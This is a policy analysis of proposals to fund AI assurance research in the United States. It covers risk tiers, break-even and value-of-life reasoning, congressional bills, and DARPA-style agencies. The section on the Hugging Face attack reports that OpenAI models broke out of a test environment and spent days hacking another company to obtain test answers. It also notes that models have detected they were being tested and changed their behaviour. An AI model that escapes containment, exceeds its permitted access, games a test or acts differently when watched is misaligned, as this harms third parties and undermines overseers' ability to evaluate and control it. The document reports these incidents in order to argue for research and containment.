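The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. Officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as NIST, would oversee it. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment research. The government would also build its own data centres, and the most sensitive would be air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). Academics would use some of the centres to study how large models work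 internally, and agencies would use them to train models on private government data.

The venture would begin by sorting AI research into three tiers of risk, much like the safety levels for biological laboratories.

| Tier | Research | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work with existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 | Companies disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private |
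| Red | High-risk work, including the largest training runs | Companies work under official supervision and do the largest runs only in secure government data centres |

Officials could roughly measure a training run's risk by its computing power, and lower the threshold if someone found a more efficient way to train models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed similar tiers and wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce them. The foundation would start with a domestic system. It points out that the idea for the atomic agency came from a 1946 American report that grew out of the Manhattan Project.

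The tiers would be regulation, although the foundation presents the project as an alternative to it. A company that could train its largest models only in a government building would in effect need a licence, and the disclosure rules would cover every AI company under US jurisdiction. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law, since even CAISI now relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. The foundation does not say what the law would contain. NIST would also be an odd choice to run a compulsory programme, because it mostly writes voluntary standards.

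The tiers are also out of date, because today's leading models are all far more powerful than GPT-4. Unless officials had raised the thresholds, they would now be supervising every major developer and perhaps supplying the computing power for each one's main product.

### Publicly funded training runs

The government would also pay to train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some that researchers had reason to think were dangerous. The aim is to learn what such models can do years before they become commercially viable. For example, researchers might train a model to misbehave and study it in isolation. The foundation considers this work too risky for a private company.

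A second use for the money is interpretability research. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron, or basic computing unit, in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour. Many of the others respond to several unrelated things. Researchers could train models whose parts are easier to interpret, but these models may perform worse, and the foundation says companies are not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Interpretability research is the proposal's strongest case for public money because it doesn't require the government to build the most powerful model in the world.

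The foundation admits that its project could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. It would rather find out under controlled conditions whether that happens, since it expects companies to reach that point anyway as computing gets cheaper. This argument depends on the project being able to contain such a system. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A true air gap is stronger because it leaves no network connection to exploit, but staff would still have to carry data in and results out.

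The project could also alarm China. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president who used to work at the Pentagon, warns in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that an effort like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI might spur China to race the United States. He is discussing projects meant to secure an American lead. The foundation's main aim is safety, but a secret programme that trained the world's most powerful models would look much the same to the Chinese government.

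### A central project compared with an ARPA portfolio

A DARPA manager funds outside teams, which choose to take part and own most of their equipment. In a central project, one organisation owns the main facilities, and many of the field's experts work to a common plan.

Some work needs a central project. Twenty universities can't each train a twentieth of a large model, and one very secure data centre is easier to guard than 20. But a central project is hard to stop or redirect once the government has built the facilities and moved people to them. If its leaders choose the wrong approach, they may spend most of the money on it, whereas a DARPA manager who backs ten teams still has seven others if three are on the wrong track.

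The original Manhattan Project reduced this risk by developing several ways of producing bomb material at once. Its leaders also knew what they were trying to make and could test whether it worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation offers the Human Genome Project as a model for federal investment in assurance. That project also had a measurable goal, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, while AI assurance as a whole has no comparable goal.

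The foundation suggests leaving some research outside central control and funding it through DARPA-style projects, competitions and focused research organisations. It also suggests giving independent safety groups a say in the priorities. These parts of the proposal could go ahead without the compulsory venture.

There is some historical support for government leadership, though less in AI than in other fields. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a dataset of 35 past American innovations, compiled for a forecasting workshop. The government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. Each category has so few cases that one or two more could change these percentages considerably. The government-led projects most often took the form of consortia and private contracts, which are closer to Kraprayoon's plan than to a compulsory venture.

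### Testing the $24 billion comparison

The foundation says the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars, and calls that "pocket change" for the federal government. It thinks "several billion dollars" would be enough to train models well beyond those of 2023, and doesn't ask for the full $24 billion. At the foundation's upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, $24 billion would have paid for 120 such runs.

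Adjusting the Manhattan Project's cost for inflation shows what its labour and materials would cost now, but understates the effort involved. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, close to 1% of the American economy's annual output. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $300 billion. Most of the money went on factories to produce bomb material, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of solving a scientific problem.

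The government would now find it much harder to get ahead of the companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the government gives the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power. A few billion dollars might have bought a lead of several years in 2023 but would not today, although it could still pay for many smaller models designed for interpretability research.

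RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that uses a larger figure for a modern equivalent. Participants learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching human-level AI within 12 months. The programme is fictional and aims to win a race, so the figure is not an estimate of what assurance would cost. It does suggest that a national project to build the most powerful models could cost much more than $24 billion.

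### RAND's $10 billion analysis

RAND's March 2026 analysis concerns the value of research, not who should run it. RAND appears to test the $10 billion without recommending it. *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a summary on the public debate website Society Speaks, says the analysis examines whether a major national investment "could be justified" under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An investment can pass that test and still be a worse use of money than something else.

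RAND researchers use break-even analysis, which starts with a policy's cost and calculates how large one uncertain quantity would have to be for the benefits to match it. Readers can then decide whether that value is believable. The method suits AI because an ordinary cost-benefit study has to estimate the benefits before subtracting the cost, and nobody has reliable odds for a disaster that has never happened. RAND's *September 11 2001 terrorist attacks*, a list of its research on that subject, includes an October 2025 report that uses a similar approach to consider "what must be true" for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

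The simplest calculation uses the cost of the research, the size of a possible loss and the share of that loss the research would prevent.

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share prevented)

To illustrate with invented figures, not RAND's, suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and $10 billion of research would reduce the damage by 10%. The research would save $100 billion if the disaster happened. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the expected savings are $10 billion, which equals the cost of the research. If the chance is higher, the expected savings exceed the cost.

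The answer changes greatly with the assumptions, as these further invented cases show.

| Possible loss | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 1% |

Two people could accept the same calculation and still disagree about the investment, because they expect a disaster to cost different amounts. If it would cost $10 trillion, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify the investment, but if it would cost $100 billion, the disaster would have to be certain.

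The break-even probability also depends on timing, because economists give less weight to savings that arrive later. If the $100 billion saving came ten years after the spending, a discount rate of 3% a year would raise the break-even probability from 10% to about 13%, and a rate of 7% would raise it to about 20%.

### Smaller accidents and wider benefits

The loss could also build up over many incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents act quickly, and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex. In earlier work, Jackson and David Frelinger described plausible incidents costing millions to billions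 of dollars.

Many such incidents could add up to a large loss. If research prevented a tenth of the damage from incidents that cost $1 billion each, a $10 billion programme would break even over 100 incidents. As records accumulate, it should also become easier to estimate how often these incidents happen, which is not true of a unique catastrophe.

But if Perrow is right that some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices, assurance research can prevent only part of the damage. Jackson himself puts more weight on how people deploy AI, and on how well companies and governments recover when it fails, than on how developers build it. The government might therefore do more good by spending some of the $10 billion on preparing for failures.

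An accident could also deprive the country of some of AI's benefits. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told the House science committee in 2023 that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Research that made people more willing to use AI could be valuable even if no disaster threatened. In an economy of about $30 trillion a year, a 0.1% rise in output for a single year would be worth $30 billion, three times the cost of the programme. Such gains make the investment much easier to justify, but a careful analysis would exclude the improvements that companies would have paid for themselves.

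### Putting a price on extinction

The economist Chad Jones applies similar reasoning to the possibility that AI could kill everyone. He starts with the $10 million that federal agencies generally use as the value of a statistical life (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for the whole US population, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. Jones concludes that even a 1% risk justifies very large spending.

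But no programme could remove the whole risk, so Jones's model also includes the effectiveness of the spending. If *s* is the share of a year's output that society should spend on reducing the risk, then:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious set of inputs, the effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 times one year's consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of a year's output. In the United States that would be more than $500 billion, and $10 billion is less than 2% of that amount.

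The model counts only the interests of people alive today, so the result doesn't require valuing future generations. But it depends on the effectiveness, for which there is almost no evidence. At an effectiveness of 0.0001, the same formula would justify only about $5 billion. Jones now works at Anthropic, on leave from Stanford. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses this and says he wrote the two papers behind the calculation before he moved.

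### Would the research succeed?

In the trillion-dollar example, spending $10 billion was certain to reduce the damage by 10%. If the research had only a 25% chance of working, the break-even probability of disaster would rise from 10% to 40%. If it had a 10% chance of working, the programme would break even only if the disaster were certain, and with any lower chance it could not break even. Economists can use break-even analysis to work out how likely the research needs to be to succeed, but they can't calculate its actual chance of success.

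In 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied whether methods for judging financial investments could improve decisions about science funding. OTA concluded that basic science was "not amenable" to the kind of economic analysis used for applied research and product development. It found that even businesses decided what research to fund mostly by discussion and judgement.

Economists have since learned more about the returns on past research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* traces this work to the 1950s and mentions estimates of the return on federally funded basic research. It also says the field still can't answer basic questions about what research investment produces, who benefits, how soon, and compared with what alternative. An average return across all of science would reveal little about the return on interpretability research, because that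 research might achieve a great deal or almost nothing.

The government can reduce the uncertainty by spending in stages. Suppose that a research project has a 25% chance of success, and that success would bring expected savings of $20 billion. If the government committed $10 billion at once, it would expect to save only $5 billion. But if the first $500 million would reveal whether the approach worked, and the government would spend the other $9.5 billion only if it did, the project would have an expected gain of about $2.1 billion after costs. Real research rarely gives such a clear answer so early, but the example shows why the power to stop a project is worth money. The leaders of a central project would find that power harder to use than DARPA's managers do.

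### Could the field absorb the money?

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend well before extra money mostly raises salaries or pays for weak projects. AI assurance is a small field. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that uses Jones's model to argue for far more spending, puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The $10 billion would cover nearly a century of spending at that rate. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as safety research, and the companies' own work is hard to measure from outside.

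Federal spending has been small too. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the NSF's AI grants, found that about 6% of the money each year went to robustness and about 2% to interpretability. Lawfare reports that total federal spending on non-defence AI research has been about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on AI wanted by fiscal year 2026. If the government spread the $10 billion over five years, the extra $2 billion a year for one part of the field would increase that total by more than half.

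Finding enough people would be the main difficulty. If half of each year's $2 billion went on staff, it would pay for nearly 2,900 people at $350,000 each, the figure the Institute for Progress uses for CAISI. Only about 50 people worldwide work on verification. Other branches of assurance are larger, but a programme that grew this fast would have to hire many people from AI companies, including some who already do assurance research there. Moving a researcher from Anthropic to a federal project at a higher salary would increase public spending but not necessarily the amount of research.

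The programme would also need people to choose and supervise the projects. DARPA's programme managers each oversee an average of a little over $40 million a year. At that rate, spending $2 billion a year would require almost 50 managers who understood AI assurance well enough to judge competing teams.

The government could spend billions faster on secure data centres, chips and large training runs, because it would not first have to train thousands of researchers. Some of this would be useful to university teams and to CAISI+. But because it is easy to spend money on equipment, officials under pressure to use their budget might buy more chips than researchers could use well, and the chips would lose value each year.

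A slower start would give the field time to grow. A programme that spent $200 million in its first year and doubled its budget annually would spend a total of $6.2 billion over five years and pass $10 billion in the sixth. Fellowships could train researchers in the early years, and the government could postpone the largest purchases until it knew which experiments needed them. Even this schedule would be demanding, because the first year's budget would be five times the $40 million listed for AI Forge.

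## Bills in Congress that would fund assurance research

Members of Congress have proposed far less money than the think tanks have. The bill that deals most directly with assurance research, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, would authorise $10 million over five years, a thousandth of the sum in RAND's analysis. An amendment to the 2025 defense bill would have directed DARPA to work on AI reliability, and a House bill would have the National Academy of Sciences award grants for safe AI. Neither specifies an amount, and none of the three measures would create an agency.

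| Measure | Who would act | Main task | Money authorised | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act (S. 3336) | Secretary of homeland security | Run at least two prize competitions | $10 million for 2026–2030 | Senate committee |
| Amendment 2900 to the defense bill | Director of DARPA | Choose and begin research on AI reliability | None | Left on the table |
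| SAFE AI Research Grants bill (H.R. 6402) | National Academy of Sciences | Plan a grant programme, then run it | None | House committee |

### Prizes for interpretability and robustness

Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* on 3 December 2025. If the bill became law, the secretary of homeland security would have 270 days to start two prize competitions, one on interpretability and one on adversarial robustness. The choice of department is unusual, since most of the think tanks' proposals rely on DARPA, the NSF or CAISI. The secretary would have to consult the NSF and NIST, among others, but the bill does not mention DARPA.

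Teams could submit frameworks, models that are easier to interpret, or basic research for the interpretability prize. The work would have to be relevant to AI products on sale or in wide use, so the prize would cover civilian systems that AI Forge mostly leaves out. When setting the judging rules, the secretary would have to consider how broadly an entry's principles apply, how useful it is in high-risk settings, and how likely it is to lead to a standard. Judges would have to estimate all three because researchers still have no agreed measure of interpretability.

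The robustness prize would be easier to judge. Teams would build capable models that resist attack in at least one high-risk application in government or industry, and the department could include red-teaming in the competition. If 30 of 100 attacks succeeded against one model and only five of 100 against another, the judges would have a clear basis for choosing between them.

The department could sign contracts and cooperative agreements, but only with organisations that would design and run the competitions. Teams would have to pay for their own research and hope to win the money back. Suppose the department offered a $4 million prize and five equally good teams each had to spend $1 million to compete. Each would have a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $800,000 on average, so a team that cared only about the money would stay out. A large AI company could afford the risk more easily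 than a university laboratory, and it would already have a model to study. The bill allows the department to reduce this problem by splitting a competition into phases and paying promising teams early.

Prizes let the government pay only for results and avoid having to pick a team in advance. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that agencies consider more prizes for work on AI safety and explainability, and says they could do so with little effect on their research budgets.

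The $10 million would have to cover both competitions and the cost of running them. The same amount would fund fewer than seven AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. The bill has a drafting error, because it authorises the money to carry out "this section", which contains only the authorisation. The sponsors presumably meant the whole act, and a committee could easily correct the wording.

The competitions would run under an existing federal law on prizes, under which an agency can't announce a cash prize until Congress has appropriated the money or someone else has promised it in writing. If Congress passed the bill without a later appropriation, the department would miss its 270-day deadline unless a company or philanthropist promised the money. The law also bars the government from taking an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent. A company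 could win with a new way of detecting deception and keep the details secret, unless the department made publication a condition of entry.

Within 180 days of the end of the first competition, the secretary would have to report to the House and Senate homeland security committees on what the competition had added to the two fields and what Congress should do next. This report may be the most useful part of the bill, because a department that had tried to judge interpretability research could tell Congress where the measurements failed before anyone spent a larger sum.

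In early September 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, still listed the bill as being with the Senate homeland security committee and showed no hearings or other activity.

### Schatz's amendment and the House grants bill

On 17 July 2025, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record as *SA 2900*, would have given DARPA's director 90 days to identify "fundamental research work streams" for testing AI models before deployment. This research would have included ways to analyse a model's internal workings and to detect hidden behaviour that could endanger a military mission. The amendment would also have required DARPA to begin research on interpretability, hardware security and ways to measure reliability.

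The hardware provisions went further than AI Forge does. Schatz wanted DARPA to protect AI systems from physical tampering and from side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secret information from signals like a chip's power use or timing. An attacker might steal a model's weights this way, a danger that AI Forge's research challenges omit.

The amendment would have required DARPA to report to Congress within a year and to share its results with other scientists, unless the results were classified or sharing them would harm national security. It provided no money, so DARPA would have had to fund the research from its existing budget. The agency could have met the requirement with a few small studies and stopped the research after making its report.

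The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, a routine step that leaves it available for senators to take up later and is not a rejection. Less than a week later, the White House published the AI Action Plan, under which DARPA went on to start AI Forge. The amendment would mainly have added legal force, because an administration can drop an item from its own plan more easily than it can ignore a deadline in a statute.

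Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* on the same day as the Senate's prize bill. Kiley's bill would give the work to the National Academy of Sciences, a private non-profit chartered by Congress. The academy would consult industry, universities and the public, then write guiding principles for a grant programme. Within a year it would send Congress a detailed proposal with a budget and funding request.

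Even if the new Congress passed this bill in January 2027, the academy's proposal might not arrive until January 2028, and the first grants would probably not come until the budget year that begins in October 2028. The bill also does not define "safe AI", so the academy would have to decide whether the money was for interpretability, security or something else. Kiley and Sylvia Garcia of Texas introduced an earlier version, *H. R. 6088*, in October 2023. PolicySoup's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* showed the new version still in the House science committee in July 2026.

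Two broader bills could also pay for some assurance research. S. 3809, summarised in Congress Docket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development*, would have the NSF award prizes for AI work in fields from farming to space. Robustness, interpretability and safety are eligible, but they would compete with more than a dozen other subjects. The *American Leadership in AI Act* has sections on CAISI, NIST research into good development practices and a national computing resource for researchers. It comes closest to creating an institution, although CAISI already exists and the computing resource has been running as a pilot.

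### The argument from the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to pass the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act as a first step. In the group's commentary, policy analyst Aaron Dorshow argues that the July attack on Hugging Face showed how badly the country needs assurance research. In that attack, OpenAI models broke out during a test of their hacking ability and spent several days attacking Hugging Face to get the test answers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

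Dorshow sees AI Forge as evidence that the administration already accepts the national security case, and as a foundation for Congress to build on. He wants lawmakers to create and adequately fund programmes for assurance research and ambitious "moonshot" projects. Philanthropists have tried to fill the funding gap, but he considers their money too limited. He thinks only the federal government can support the research at the scale, consistency and diversity it needs.

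He gives no budget, does not say what a moonshot would try to achieve and proposes no new institution. He thinks scale is the problem, but his first step, the Senate bill, is very small. Its $10 million is $2 million a year, about 2% of the estimated $100 million that the world spent on AI safety in 2024. The bill's value would have to come mainly from getting Congress to fund the field at all.

Whether the attack supports more research depends on which failure matters most. One was a failure of containment, which can be addressed without a scientific breakthrough. Dorshow's statement that there is "no line of code to fix" is true of the models' decision to attack, but he also cites reports that the agents shared vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and engineers can usually patch those. OpenAI could also have physically isolated the test environment, or watched it closely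 enough to stop an attack before it had lasted for days.

OpenAI also has good reason to pay for such measures itself. An attack on another company brings bad publicity and possibly lawsuits, and Kraprayoon expects companies to fix this kind of problem without a subsidy. If a weak test environment were the only problem, inspections or a legal duty to contain dangerous models would be a better response than research grants.

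Containment has limits, however. An AI agent that books travel or repairs software must connect to other systems, so its owner can't isolate it. Dorshow also points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A company could keep a model contained during every test and still learn little about what it would do afterwards. Researchers need better methods to find out why a model attacks another company's computers, and whether retraining has removed the tendency or only hidden it.

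The attack therefore supports both, but better containment is needed first because engineers can start on it immediately. The attack is weaker support for the bill that Dorshow recommends. The bill's robustness prize is for models that resist attack, but in July OpenAI's models were the attackers and nobody was attacking them. A perfectly robust model might have done the same thing. The interpretability prize is more relevant, but the most relevant field is AI control, which AI Forge funds and the bill has no prize for.

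In October the group turned to disclosure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the group's plan to make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. The plan is not a research programme, but disclosure might help officials decide which research to fund.

### The new Congress and the veto

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither Hassan nor Banks was up for election, so they could reintroduce their bill.

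More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, which gives the new members a reason to act. But so far, incoming Democratic leaders have talked mostly about investigations and subpoenas, which could take up much of the time and attention available for AI.

Another difficulty is that jurisdiction over the research is split among committees. The prize bill went to the Senate homeland security committee and the grants bill to the House science committee, while the armed services committees oversee DARPA. A single committee on AI could consider the research as a whole. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled one out in October, but Lau and colleagues say some future committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported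 a joint committee on AI, then lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he said after the election, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). If everyone votes, an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks this makes strong AI regulation very difficult for now.

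Trump objects to rules that might slow American companies, so research funding should face less resistance. His own administration started AI Forge, and the prize bill has a Republican sponsor and would not require companies to do anything. Trump also signed a bipartisan bill on energy and construction permits on 3 December, although *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) describes this as a rare case of him working with Democrats. A small research bill is more likely to fail because Congress doesn't make time for it than because the president vetoes it.

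### Defense and spending bills

Congress has little time for small bills, so their sponsors often attach them to a bill that it has to pass. The most reliable of these is the annual defense authorisation. The fiscal year 2026 version became law with nearly all the AI provisions from the House and Senate drafts, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped shape several of them, including a requirement that intelligence agencies track and evaluate how their AI systems perform. An amendment that is submitted but never taken up, like Schatz's in July 2025, isn't part of either draft and lacks that advantage.

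In July, the House passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The research part of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on DARPA's power to hire experts but none on AI assurance. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release a final text within days.

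Other AI measures have done better. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that three bills to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China had secured a place in the final package. Their supporters had worked on them for months and had obtained approval from House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate banking committee. The prize bill would probably need similar approval from the leaders of the homeland security committees. A provision can easily be dropped at this stage, as happened in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got Banks's bill on chip exports removed from the package.

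The annual spending bills would have to fund any research in the defense bill, and Congress had not finished those either. A temporary law was funding the government until 11 December. In early December negotiators were discussing an extension to late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Democrats wanted the extension to restrict spending on military operations against Iran, so a dispute unrelated to AI could delay assurance research.

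The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), sees a distinct possibility that the Pentagon will be funded by a temporary law for the whole year. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding, so AI Forge could probably continue, but a new DARPA programme would have to wait. If the Commerce Department were funded the same way, CAISI would probably stay at $10 million instead of receiving the $27 million the president requested.

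The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. One tenth of 1% of that would be $46 million, more than four times what the prize bill would authorise over five years.

Wiblin thinks the most obvious AI item for Democrats to seek in a spending deal is proper funding for CAISI. This is realistic because the president has already requested an increase and Obernolte, a Republican, wants a larger one. But the funding would mostly pay for testing. Long-range research would need a separate request, probably for a programme line at DARPA or the NSF.

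### Clayton's task force

The administration is conducting its own review of AI policy. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the president's preferred term for AI. The task force will coordinate federal work on AI and report within 120 days on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role. It will not serve as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*.

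Clayton could still recommend research. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force must suggest responses to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks while avoiding excessive regulation. Funding better defences would satisfy both instructions. The task force includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose office oversees DARPA. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* also names the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office as members. None of the named members comes from the NSF or CAISI, so civilian research has no obvious advocate.

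Clayton leads the intelligence agencies, which have wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models, so his report may focus more on who should test AI than on who should fund the science behind the tests. Counted from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, which is also the legal deadline for the president's budget request for fiscal year 2028. Presidents often submit their budgets late, but if this budget is on time, Clayton would have to settle any request for research money with the White House budget office before he publishes his findings.

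## Whether to build on DARPA or found a new agency

If Congress or the administration decides to pay for more assurance research, it can give the money to DARPA or create a new agency. Since 2002 the federal government has created five agencies modelled on DARPA, for homeland security, intelligence, energy, health and infrastructure. Some received large budgets from the start and one received almost nothing, so their history is some evidence of what a sixth would need.

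### Five copies of DARPA

The oldest copy of DARPA is the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA). The encyclopedia article *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* dates it to 2002 and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version, to 2006. Congress created HSARPA in the law that set up the Department of Homeland Security, and authorised a $500 million fund for its research. But the law did not give HSARPA's director the control over money that DARPA's director has. HSARPA's director reports to the head of the department's science directorate, and the agency's money came through the directorate's budget. When a new head reorganised the directorate in 2006, HSARPA kept only a small portfolio of high-risk projects.

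IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The government formed IARPA largely from existing intelligence research offices, so the agency began with an existing portfolio. Its budget is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it has been worth the money.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has the fullest public record. Congress authorised it in 2007 but gave it no substantial money until the February 2009 economic stimulus law, which provided $400 million. Its director reports to the energy secretary, not to the head of another research office. The National Academies spent several years reviewing the agency and strongly endorsed it, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The review found that ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion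 to over 1,700 projects, an average of about $2.5 million each. At least 173 companies grew out of those projects and have raised $15.2 billion from private investors.

These totals show that a civilian department can run DARPA's method for more than 15 years and interest private investors in the results. But they don't measure how many of the companies would have formed without ARPA-E, and a company can raise money without producing cheap energy.

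The Biden administration proposed the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) in its budget request for fiscal year 2022. Congress provided $1 billion that year, before it wrote the agency into law, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (Sekar and Gallo, 2023). The health secretary had 30 days to decide where in the department to put the agency. As a compromise, he placed it inside the National Institutes of Health but had its director report directly to him, according to an earlier report of the same title (Sekar and Gallo, 2022).

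The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Infrastructure (ARPA-I) was the last of the five to start funding research. The table compares how long each agency waited for money and how much it received.

| Agency | Parent | Created | First money | Delay | Later funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA | Department of Homeland Security | 2002 | 2003, within the science directorate's budget | About 1 year | Small share of the directorate's budget after 2006 |
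| IARPA | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 2006 | 2007, amount classified | About 1 year | Classified |
| ARPA-E | Department of Energy | 2007 | $400 million in 2009 | About 18 months | About $350 million for 2026 |
| ARPA-H | Department of Health and Human Services | 2022 | $1 billion in 2022, before its statute | None | $1.5 billion for 2026, $945 million requested for 2027 |
| ARPA-I | Department of Transportation | 2021 | First grant, of $8 million, in 2025 | About 3½ years | $5 million expected to be committed in 2026, nothing in 2027 |

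### What ARPA-I did without much money

Congress authorised ARPA-I in the infrastructure law of November 2021. The agency's legal basis looks strong on paper. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §119*, a summary of the statute, the Department of Transportation must request ARPA-I's funding separately and keep it apart from its other funds. The director had to produce a research roadmap by October 2022, and the department could ask the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the agency by December 2024.

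Without a substantial budget, ARPA-I mostly held meetings. It brought experts together in December 2022, and the White House hosted ARPA-I's first summit in June 2023, 19 months after the law passed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions* (2023) still described ARPA-I as "newly-formed". A national listening tour then stopped in four cities between September 2023 and June 2024. When the evaluation was due, the agency had not yet started a research project to evaluate.

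The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Listening Matters for Moonshot Programs* calls the tour a success because it gathered ideas from 280 experts and built a network that the agency can draw on. The Federation helped design the tour, so it has an interest in how people see the results. The tour may have been a success, and DARPA's managers also consult widely before they start a programme. But the tour's report says that the ideas would help set priorities "once fully resourced", so the agency was asking experts what to fund before it had much money.

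ARPA-I made its first grant in May 2025, to the University of Maine, for research on using composite materials and AI to build bridges. The grant was worth $8 million, according to the University of Maine's *BDN reports on $8M federal investment in ASCC bridge development* (2025), and the agency can extend the partnership for up to two years at $6 million a year (Bangor Daily News, 2025). The researchers hope to build bridges at half the cost and in half the time, and to make them last twice as long, a goal as ambitious as a DARPA programme's.

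ARPA-I was less like DARPA in how it chose the team. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Bridge and Other Transportation Infrastructure Research Program*, Congress's 2024 spending law allowed ARPA-I to give the bridge money to a university in the northeast that had led a regional transportation centre. Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, had secured the funding. ARPA-I held a competition for the grant, but few universities could enter under the law's conditions.

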